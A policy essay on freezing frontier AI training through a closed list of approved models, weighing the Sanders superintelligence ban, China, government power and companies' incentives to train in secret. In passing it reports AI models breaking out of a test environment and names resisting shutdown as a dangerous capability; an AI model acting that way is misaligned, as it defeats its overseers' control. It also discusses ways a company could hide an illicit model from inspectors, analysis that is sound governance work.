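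People who want the chips gone would destroy them in advance, along with the factories that make them. Their strongest argument is the time a country would need to rebuild, which MIRI thinks might be a decade or more. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because they would look for large groups of chips that nobody was allowed to own instead of working out what millions of lawful chips were doing.

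A milder policy would ban the production of new AI chips and let the existing ones wear out. Most chips stay in use for only a few years, so the world's stock would gradually shrink while people went on using current models. Ending production would also end the smuggling of new chips, though inspectors would still have to check that chip plants had not secretly restarted. Early in such a ban, a breakout to frontier training would be nearly as quick as under a frozen list. The warning time would lengthen only as chips failed, and the public would then start to lose the services that the freeze was meant to preserve.

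Switching chips off takes effect immediately, but owners can switch them on again, so it adds little warning time unless inspectors control the site. It could still be necessary in an emergency. The AI Futures Project expects that if the United States and China had to pause suddenly, without preparing any checks, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a much weaker restraint. Their bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes further laws, according to the bill text from Sanders's office. This would limit growth in computing power but leave companies free to train new models in the data centres they have. A frozen whitelist would do roughly the reverse, banning new frontier training while letting computing power grow.

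In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, argue that a moratorium would not address the danger because better algorithms let existing data centres run stronger models. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train and that developers can now match for about $73. They also object that a country acting alone would give up economic and military strength for nothing. They want limits on chips and other ingredients of superintelligence to take effect only after enough countries have joined.

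Supporters of a frozen list would answer that a government is more likely to sign a treaty, and less likely to hide chips, if it can keep using AI. This argument is weaker if the freeze has to last for decades, because the longer the chips remain, the more likely it is that somebody will eventually use them for banned training.

### A legal ban on superintelligence

Another strict approach is to ban superintelligence itself, whatever chips or methods produce it. Sanders announced such a bill on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the details on 23 September.

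Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

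The bill's effect on existing models depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

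This is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and it could cover models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. If the agency agreed with him, Astra would be illegal and officials would supervise its destruction, whereas a whitelist frozen that evening would probably have included it.

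Models that fell short of the definition would not be permanently protected either. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing such a capability would usually require further training, and under a strict list the retrained model would count as new and unlisted. The summary leaves open whether a deployed model would need approval to stay in service.

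Supporters of the bill could therefore say that a frozen list allows models because they are old, even if they are dangerous. Leahy and Alfour add that companies give away strategic technology by letting the public use their best models, since Chinese developers can distil them and criminals can use them for cyberattacks. A frozen list would leave the approved models open to both uses.

Supporters of the list have good answers to some of these objections. The authority can leave a dangerous model off the list or remove it later. People who distil a frozen model could catch up with it but could not keep learning from stronger successors. Supporters have no such answer to the objection about cyberattacks, because a model that helps criminals today would go on helping them for as long as it stayed in service.

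For AI short of superintelligence, the bill is less strict than a frozen list. Once the agency had written its rules, companies could resume training and, with approval, release models better than today's. Regulators would then have to judge how close each new model came to the prohibited level, perhaps before training had finished. MIRI chose to limit training because such judgements are unreliable, and a freeze avoids them by preventing models from advancing beyond today's level.

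Some employees of the leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. By the end of November, Lotz was reporting that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

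## The case against any freeze

President Trump opposes any AI slowdown. In September 2026, days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen," according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump was talking about a slowdown in general. Other opponents were attacking the Sanders bill, or proposals that the government approve new models before release. Two of their objections, that people would lose the benefits of better AI and that China would pull ahead, apply to every kind of freeze. They also worry that restraint would give the government too much power or protect the leading AI companies, and these worries apply even more to a closed list.

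### What people would lose

On the day Sanders announced his bill, Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake." He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. In his view, the benefits of AI are already tangible, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative.

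A freeze would deny people whatever newer models could have done better. They would keep the benefits they already have. A hospital could go on using an approved model to read scans, and a drug company could spend years finding new uses for it. If the freeze ended after two years, most of the gains from newer models would be delayed rather than lost, but they would come too late for patients who died in the meantime. The loss would also be greater the faster AI would otherwise have improved, which is a problem for the many supporters of a freeze who expect very rapid improvement.

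Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman make a broader economic argument in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They cite a Wall Street Journal report that projects $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, and research by Federal Reserve staff which found that this investment has already added to American growth. But projected company spending is a poor measure of what the public will gain, and some of the new data centres would still be useful for running listed models. Thierer and Thielman also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, because he wants AI profits to pay for public programmes and his bill would shrink those profits. This objection applies to Sanders, but not to supporters of a freeze who never planned to fund programmes that way.

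Castro also argues that people exaggerate the danger. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), he responds to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro says there is no historical record or empirical model from which to calculate such a number. For AI to kill everyone, he says, it would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to pursue them. People would have to fail to notice or contain it, and it would then have to overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but Castro sees little evidence that all of it will happen.

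How reassuring this is depends on how likely each of the five steps is. If each had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance, and at 80% each it would have about a 33% chance. If nobody can calculate the probability of extinction, that also rules out calculating that it is low.

Castro compares the fear of AI with earlier fears that came to nothing, such as the idea that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. The comparison is weak because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, while AI developers have no such evidence. OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment.

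Castro has a better argument about safety research. More capable AI could help researchers test safeguards, find security flaws and understand how models work inside, so a freeze would deny them better tools. People who want to pace AI development largely agree, but they want it to go slowly enough for people to use the tools. Castro wants safety work to proceed alongside development without slowing it, which is safe only if the tools improve at least as fast as the dangers. He is right that nobody has shown that more capable AI must be harder to control, but nobody has shown the opposite either. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

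Some critics of the Sanders bill would accept a different kind of freeze. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban by one country, but writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. He would use the time to develop better ideas about regulation and alignment.

### Whether China would stop too

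David Sacks, who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026 and still advises Trump, is the best-known proponent of the argument about China. In June he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks warned that other countries "won't play by our rules" if the United States burdens itself with regulation, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was objecting to bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. A ban on frontier training would hold American companies back far more than either.

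Other opponents also cite competition with China. Castro warned in a statement for ITIF that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does." House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The argument predates all the models now in dispute. Fox News reported that experts made the same argument to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023, a month after the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

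This is a strong objection to a freeze in the United States alone. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants a halt, estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up. But the objection depends on China continuing to train, so it is much weaker against a freeze that binds both countries and that each can verify. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the United States is thinking about pausing or pacing AI development, it needs to get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint in return.

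Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, doubts that even a joint freeze could last. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, he considers the most careful proposal, a slowdown of the most capable systems that would begin at an agreed level of risk and that the few countries able to build them could verify. Each government would have to give up an advantage, trusting that its rival was doing the same, so he thinks the agreement "fails the moment one suspects defection." He accepts that nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules but not for enforcing them, because "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." He cites American controls on chip exports as an example, since the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington tightening them.

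Inspectors would, however, check data centres, which are much harder to hide than models. The SMIC example concerns a restriction that one country imposed on another against its will. A government that had agreed to a freeze and wanted it to last would have less reason to evade it. Amir's argument about suspicion is harder to answer. The agreement may survive a suspicion if inspectors can settle it within weeks, but otherwise he is probably right.

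Amir would replace the freeze with restraints that he thinks countries would observe whatever their rivals did. His main examples are a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, and hotlines between governments for crises involving AI. Governments seem likely to maintain the hotlines regardless of what rivals do, as he says. They may not keep the rule on lethal force, because a commander who expects the enemy's drones to decide faster has a reason to stop requiring human authorisation. Neither measure would stop a company from training a model it could not control.

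A joint freeze would also preserve any lead one country already had. Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. It might, if the gap were small and Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI more than coming second. Judging by Kimi K3, the gap is small in at least some respects, which weakens the case for the United States halting alone but may strengthen the case for a joint freeze.

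China's public response to American talk of a slowdown has been hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's September essay, which had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts told the state-backed Global Times that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both aim to contain China. But the same experts called for more coordination between major economies, and a joint freeze need not include the export ban that offended Beijing. Under MIRI's draft treaty, China could buy chips if it accepted inspection. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026), published before a meeting of the two presidents, advises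 against relying on them for a slowdown but also against ruling them out.

### Who decides which models may run

Thierer and Thielman fear the American government at least as much as the Chinese one. They call the Sanders bill "an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech in America." The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and nobody can know in advance how long the pause would last. It would affect speech because many people now use language models to find information and to write, and an official who can choose the models can influence what those people read.

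This argument assumes that officials would misuse the power, and it is stronger if they would not have that power without a freeze. American officials already have some of it. In July 2026, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* described a new government programme, Gold Eagle, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would need approval for the list of partners allowed to use their most advanced models. The White House replied that it does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But in June the government made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, and Amir notes that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The Trump administration did this without a new law from Congress, while opposing a slowdown.

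Without government control, AI companies themselves decide who gets frontier models. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, a June 2026 edition of a newsletter on AI politics, called this choice "a new form of power" and found it uncomfortable that a private company should hold so much of it. Still, a customer turned away by one company can try another, whereas a model that a government leaves off a closed list would be unavailable from every declared data centre.

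Officials have little to decide if the list includes every model on public sale on a certain date. If they may leave out or remove dangerous models, as supporters of a list want, they can also abuse that power. For example, a government could remove a model that answers questions about a minister's finances when other models avoid them, and claim that it is a security risk. The public would find it hard to tell whether the risk was real. Published reasons and a right of appeal to the courts would help, although governments often keep evidence about security risks secret.

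A strict list could also restrict speech even if nobody abused it. People who thought all the listed models had the same political bias could not retrain one of them or train a frontier competitor. They could change a model's instructions, but that might not remove the bias. An international list would add to the problem, because the US and Chinese governments have very different ideas about what a model may say. If each could veto entries, some models might stay off the list for reasons unrelated to safety.

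### Whether the leading companies want protection

Sacks has long suspected the motives of companies that warn about AI. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules written in its own favour. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

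When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told them to go ahead. He wrote that, as the companies at the frontier, they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he objected to Anthropic's request for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety, replying that they should stop pretending they needed one "so you can form a cartel." He also rejected an approval process for models and preferred to rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the wider fear of AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

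Sacks is right to ask who would gain. A closed list would shield the companies whose models are on it from newcomers with better models. But these companies have asked only for pacing, and a freeze would probably hurt their investors badly. Even if a company did profit from its warnings, they could still be true. Many people who want a freeze also have nothing to sell. MIRI does not sell AI models, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September before warning that people who build advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

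His own remedies have gaps. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Companies could agree to slow down together, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested. A government freeze would avoid that problem because every company would be obeying the same law instead of making a private deal. Product liability works well for ordinary harms, and the European Union will extend strict liability to standalone software from 9 December. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if a disaster would leave nobody to sue.

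Sacks has also mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI," after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good argument for licensing, but it gives little support to a frozen list. Carmakers and drug companies can release new products once regulators approve them, whereas a frozen list would bar AI companies from doing so at the frontier.

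In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Castro describes a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI and curb the influence of the big technology companies. If Sacks is right about who gains from restraint, a closed list would slow AI as these politicians want, but it would also strengthen the companies they hope to weaken.

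## Whether a freeze removes the commercial reason to train

Sacks suspects that AI companies want restraint because it would protect the products they already sell. Some supporters of a halt expect the same self-interest to make companies comply with it. If data centres may run only listed models, a company that trains model C in secret cannot sell it, because serving customers would mean running it on chips that inspectors check. In its strongest form, the claim is that training C would lose money even if nobody found out.

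PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* makes a milder version of this argument. The group, which campaigns for a treaty to halt work on the largest general models, worries that a ban could drive development underground. It proposes tracking chip sales to find secret projects, and says "the fact that there no longer is a business incentive" would help reduce the number of such projects.

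A closed list strengthens a training ban by making an illegally trained model harder to sell. If the law only limits the size of training runs, a company could break the limit, describe the resulting model, C, as a small model trained with unusually good algorithms, and sell it. The authority would then have to work out what happened in a training run that ended months ago. Under a closed list it doesn't need to know, because running C is illegal however the company trained it. A product with millions of users is also harder to hide than a training run known to a few dozen people. The company could best disguise C by serving it under model A's name, but this would work only if inspectors could not tell the two apart.

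### The return on a hidden model

A company that is considering a forbidden training run can estimate its return as follows:

Return = V(internal use) + V(sale after the freeze ends) + V(sale outside the regime) − training cost − (chance of detection × penalty)

- V(internal use) is what the company gains by using the new model itself, beyond what it could do with the best listed model.
- V(sale after the freeze ends) is the profit from selling the model once that is legal, multiplied by the chance that the freeze ends while the model is still worth buying.
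- V(sale outside the regime) is the profit from customers whom the rules do not reach, such as buyers in countries that never joined.
- Training cost covers chips, power, data and staff. It includes whatever the company could have earned by putting the same chips to lawful use.
- The chance of detection times the penalty is the expected punishment. A 20% chance of losing $10 billion counts as $2 billion.

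The strong claim is that the return on training is negative even if the expected punishment is zero. Whether that is true depends on the numbers. The figures in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars, and "sales" means revenue minus the cost of serving customers.

| | No freeze | Freeze, low internal value | Freeze, high internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales now | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal use | 1 | 1 | 3 |
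| Sale after the freeze (30% × 3) | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sale outside the regime | – | 0 | 0 |
| Training cost | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Return before penalties | 5 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

If C's internal value is low, the company would expect to lose $100 million, so it would have no commercial reason to train C even if it were sure of getting away with it. But the return would be slightly positive if managers put the chance of the freeze ending in time at 34% instead of 30%.

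If a new model would be highly valuable for internal use, only the fear of punishment would deter the company from training it. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $9.5 billion ($1.9 billion divided by 0.2) to deter the company, and at a 5% chance it must exceed $38 billion. An authority could probably impose a loss that large more easily by barring the offender from selling listed models than by fining it. The threat of prison might also deter executives even when the chance of detection is low enough that the company would expect to profit.

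### What a new model earns from customers

The best public estimate for a single generation of models suggests that immediate sales were a weaker motive for training than the table implies. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) examines OpenAI's finances from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing power that served its users, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. GPT-5 had not earned that back when a successor replaced it after four months on sale.

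This calculation is rough, because the revenue includes OpenAI's older models and some of the research will have helped later ones. Sevilla and colleagues argue that companies have a reason to train even an unprofitable model, because it shows progress, which attracts customers and helps the company raise money for the next generation. A freeze would remove most of that motive too, because a company would struggle to impress investors with a model it had to hide and could not promise them a lawful successor.

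Sales have since become a larger reward for training new models. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the programmer Simon Willison. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* similarly estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. A ban on selling new models therefore takes away a larger reward in late 2026 than it would have a year earlier.

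Some of this money probably depends on having a new model, because software developers, at least, switch quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* draws on a service through which more than 200,000 teams send requests to hundreds of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the traffic within the Sonnet family in its first full month, although the older versions were still available. Vercel reported in the July 2026 edition that GLM 5.2 had entered the service's top models by volume two weeks after release. These customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably move faster than most.

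Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar turnover in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The leading model usually held first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier.

Their other findings suggest that a new frontier model has less commercial value. Programmers use models close to the frontier, but people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. More than half of firms use a single model in any given month, and most of the others use one model for over 90% of their work. New Sonnet models mainly took customers from older Sonnet models, so Anthropic would have earned some of that revenue without releasing them.

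The company would have earned it only as long as no rival released something better. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model of GPT-5 within three months. Companies train partly to avoid losing customers, and a closed list removes that motive for all of them at once because none of them can sell a new model. This seems to be the most persuasive part of the incentive argument, but it requires each company to believe that the list binds its competitors.

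### What the chips would otherwise do

A company that secretly trains a model gives up whatever else it could have done with those chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development, including training, and about half to serve users. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development. Reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research computing and $1.8 billion, less than a third of the total, for inference, which is the computing used to serve users.

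Other companies spend proportionally more on research. A chart on the data site Voronoi shows that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $180 million on computing for research and $10 million on inference. Epoch AI published a breakdown of spending at the same companies, but its split for Anthropic is based on press reports of the company's own projections, so it is less certain than one from audited accounts.

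A freeze would therefore end the current use of perhaps half of a leading company's chips. If customers wanted more answers from listed models than the company could supply, it would give up revenue by using those chips for secret training. In 2025, OpenAI earned roughly $1.50 for each dollar it spent on inference (about $13.1 billion in revenue against $8.8 billion in inference spending). At that rate, chips that cost $2 billion to use for training could have brought in $3 billion from customers. Counting the cost as $3 billion instead of $2 billion lowers the return in the table's middle column from −0.1 to −1.1.

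But if customers did not want the extra answers, the chips would stand idle while the company kept paying for them. A secret run would then add little cost beyond power and staff. If that added cost came to 0.5, the return would be +1.4, so a glut of computing power would make cheating much more attractive. A glut seems unlikely at the start of a freeze. In May 2026 Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said the company was short of computing power for every purpose and could put much more to use very quickly, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A glut could develop after a few years of new chips and more efficient inference.

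The timing of the freeze also affects the cost. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs for its released models. A company that had finished its experiments when the freeze began would already have paid most of the cost of model C. Its managers would compare the return with the cost of the final run alone, which might be less than $2 billion.

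### What a model is worth inside the company

Rao also gave a rough idea in the interview of what internal use is worth. He said that if Anthropic's employees stopped using its models, the company could serve "billions of dollars of revenue" with the freed computing power. A company that gives up billions in sales presumably expects at least as much in return. He said the models were helping to build the next generation, and that Anthropic kept a minimum amount of computing power for developing models even when that made it harder to serve customers.

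Rao's figure is too high for the formula in one respect, because it covers everything Anthropic's models do for its staff. The formula counts only what model C would add to the listed models, which the staff could keep using. Much of the benefit he described was also faster progress towards a better product, which the company could not sell during a freeze. Such research pays only if the freeze ends or the company finds a buyer elsewhere.

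A company could still make money from C without selling access to it, by selling what C produced, such as software or a drug design. C might also make the listed models cheaper to run. In an investor video that Willison transcribed in November 2026, Anthropic said that adapting its software to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. That year its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help. If C could find savings that the listed models had missed, the company would earn more on every lawful answer it sold. An inspector who checked the weights in the data centre would find that they matched the listed model A.

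Secrecy would limit these gains. Rule 1 of the specimen regime bars declared data centres from running C for anyone, including the company's own staff, so the company would need hidden chips or a way past the checks. It would also have to keep C from most of its employees, because a tool that thousands of people use every day does not stay secret for long. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees by the end of 2025. A few dozen researchers might keep C secret, but their copies would need a lot of chips to do work comparable to a whole company's.

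*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes one way a small group might make rapid progress out of sight. The group lets a model use far more computation than usual on each problem, so that its answers improve. The group then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra computation, and repeats the process with that model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It started from random play and within 36 hours was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

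Ord was unsure whether the method would work for language models, and pointed out that no laboratory had been seen using it successfully on them. If it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. A freeze would forbid this because each round involves training, but the company would not need any customers during the process.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. A company that believes this would value a better research model very highly, even one it could not sell for years. If a leading company in late 2026 expects training to resume, the table's right-hand column is probably closer to the truth than the middle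 one.

The AI Futures Project's inference-only rule, combined with a closed list of approved models, would make it harder for a company to speed up its research with a secret model, because its staff could not openly do AI research on its chips.

### Buyers outside the regime

If China joined the freeze, a large American company would probably sell little to the countries outside it. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Few customers in the remaining countries could replace the ones a company risked losing at home.

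A single buyer could still pay a lot. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that distillation by rival developers had accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue before it curbed the practice. Willison calculates that these rivals spent more than half a billion dollars in one quarter. Developers outside a freeze would want answers from model C even more, because no lawful model would be as good. The company that trained model C could also sell the weights, but that would create a competitor it could not control.

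### Preparing for the end

The value of a later sale depends heavily on when people expect the freeze to end. If the government announces that the freeze will last exactly two years, the 30% chance in the example becomes nearly 100%, a later sale is worth 3 instead of 0.9, and the return in the middle column rises to about +2. The company would do best to train C shortly before the deadline, because it would have to keep the secret for less time and C would be less likely to be out of date. A freeze with a fixed end would therefore be hardest to enforce in its last few months.

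C's advantage might not last long after that, because every other company could start training on the same day. If a leading model stays ahead for about four months, as GPT-5 roughly did, cheating would bring four months of extra sales. That was worth about $2 billion in gross profit to OpenAI in 2025, so the invented figure of 3 is reasonable. It would be too low if the company could use its head start to improve its models faster than anyone else.

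Companies could also prepare without breaking the five rules of the specimen regime, which do not cover research. In its investor video, Anthropic described "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train a model of the same quality with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that needed 100 units of computing power needs only 25, or the company can use 100 units to train a model that would have needed 400. Multipliers combine, so two fourfold improvements give a factor of 16. A company that collected such methods during the freeze could use all of them in its first lawful training run.

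Better chips would add to this. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose, who notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years, but only about 1.7-fold over a two-year freeze. Combined with one fourfold multiplier, the two-year gain would still make the same budget go about seven times as far. PauseAI takes the problem seriously, although it thinks there are strong arguments that such a jump is unlikely. It would also pause the relevant research on chips and algorithms, but admits that limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce.

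The leading companies could afford to wait. Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz. At its recent rate of spending on computing, close to $40 billion a year, that would last more than three years without any revenue. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing power, which would give it a strong reason to press for an early end to the freeze. Many savers would be on its side, since Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. Managers who saw that pressure build might reasonably think the freeze was more likely to end soon, which would raise the expected return on cheating.

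PauseAI proposes a pause with no end date, to be lifted only when there is good enough agreement that developers know how to build safe AI of any power. If governments kept to that, a company could not plan around a deadline, and a model trained in secret by old methods would probably fail the new safety requirements. The authority could also refuse to admit any model, even after the freeze, unless inspectors had watched its training from the start, so Model C could never go on sale. But the company would still have learned from C which methods worked, and could train a lawful copy before its rivals caught up.

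### Why governments have a different motive

PauseAI is probably right that a freeze would reduce secret training by companies, but it goes too far in saying that there would no longer be a business incentive. Its reasoning also applies poorly to its main worry, that a "rogue (state) actor" might develop AI in secret, because a government that wants a better model for its armed forces or spies doesn't need customers.

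In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. An intelligence agency would want to be the only one with such a model. A freeze could make a secret model more valuable to a government, because people defending computer networks against it could use only the models on the list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government values model C at $20 billion and can train it for $2 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $90 billion to deter it. A government cannot be fined like a company, and PauseAI accepts that enforcement might require economic sanctions or, in extreme cases, military action.

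Governments also have more reason than companies to fear a rival's secret model, because it could be used to attack a country but takes no customers from a company while it stays hidden. A government that suspects its rival of cheating therefore has more reason to cheat too. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the present race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

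A government could also restore the business incentive by paying a company to train a new frontier model for it. The company would then have a guaranteed buyer and some protection from prosecution, and the officials meant to inspect its data centres would work for the same government that was buying the model. Inspectors from other countries would be much harder to influence.

The loss of ordinary sales would still make such a project more expensive. At present, customers and investors pay for most frontier research, and a government that wants a better model can usually wait for a company to build one. Under a freeze, it would have to pay for the work itself. Anthropic's computing alone now costs close to $40 billion a year, though a single secret project could cost much less, especially if it started from an existing model and hired people who had already done the experiments. Even so,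 few governments could find the money, chips and engineers, and the United States and China are the most likely to have all three.

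## What may go on the list and what may change in a listed model

Anyone who secretly trains a new model gains only the capabilities it has beyond those of the listed models. The size of that advantage depends on which models the authority lists and how far their owners may improve them. Listing only old models increases the advantage, and with it the incentive to cheat. Letting owners improve listed models freely reduces that incentive, but then the freeze does little to stop AI from becoming more capable.

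### How an authority would draw up the list

The simplest list contains every model on public sale on a certain date. Officials would not have to judge any model, but they would have to choose the date carefully. If they announced the date in advance, companies would rush half-tested models onto the market to qualify. A date shortly before the announcement would remove that incentive, but companies would then have to withdraw anything they had released in between.

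Companies also own models they have never released. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Only the developer has had time to observe such a model, so an authority should probably leave it off the list. Unless inspectors sealed or deleted the weights, the developer could use the model as soon as the freeze ended.

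A list based only on dates would include some dangerous models, so an authority would probably want safety tests as well. The results depend on how much computing power the model may use during the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that tests with a fixed compute budget increasingly understate what newer models can do. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, would test for dangerous abilities at the largest compute budget a deployed model may use. Even then, a pass shows only that the testers found no danger, so tests are more useful for keeping a model off the list than for showing that it belongs there.

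An authority also has to be able to remove a model from the list when a flaw appears. It could borrow the procedure for changing training limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, which has no list of models. Under that procedure, the head of the technical body may change a limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto it.

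Under the same procedure, an official could suspend model A on the day somebody showed that it would help design a pathogen. But either government could restore it a month later by refusing to approve the suspension, and the government whose company sells model A would be the most likely to refuse. The authority could instead keep a suspended model off the list until both governments agreed to restore it, but each government could then block the return of a rival's product for commercial reasons. Written criteria would limit both abuses. For example, a suspension could become permanent once one American and one Chinese laboratory had reproduced the failure.

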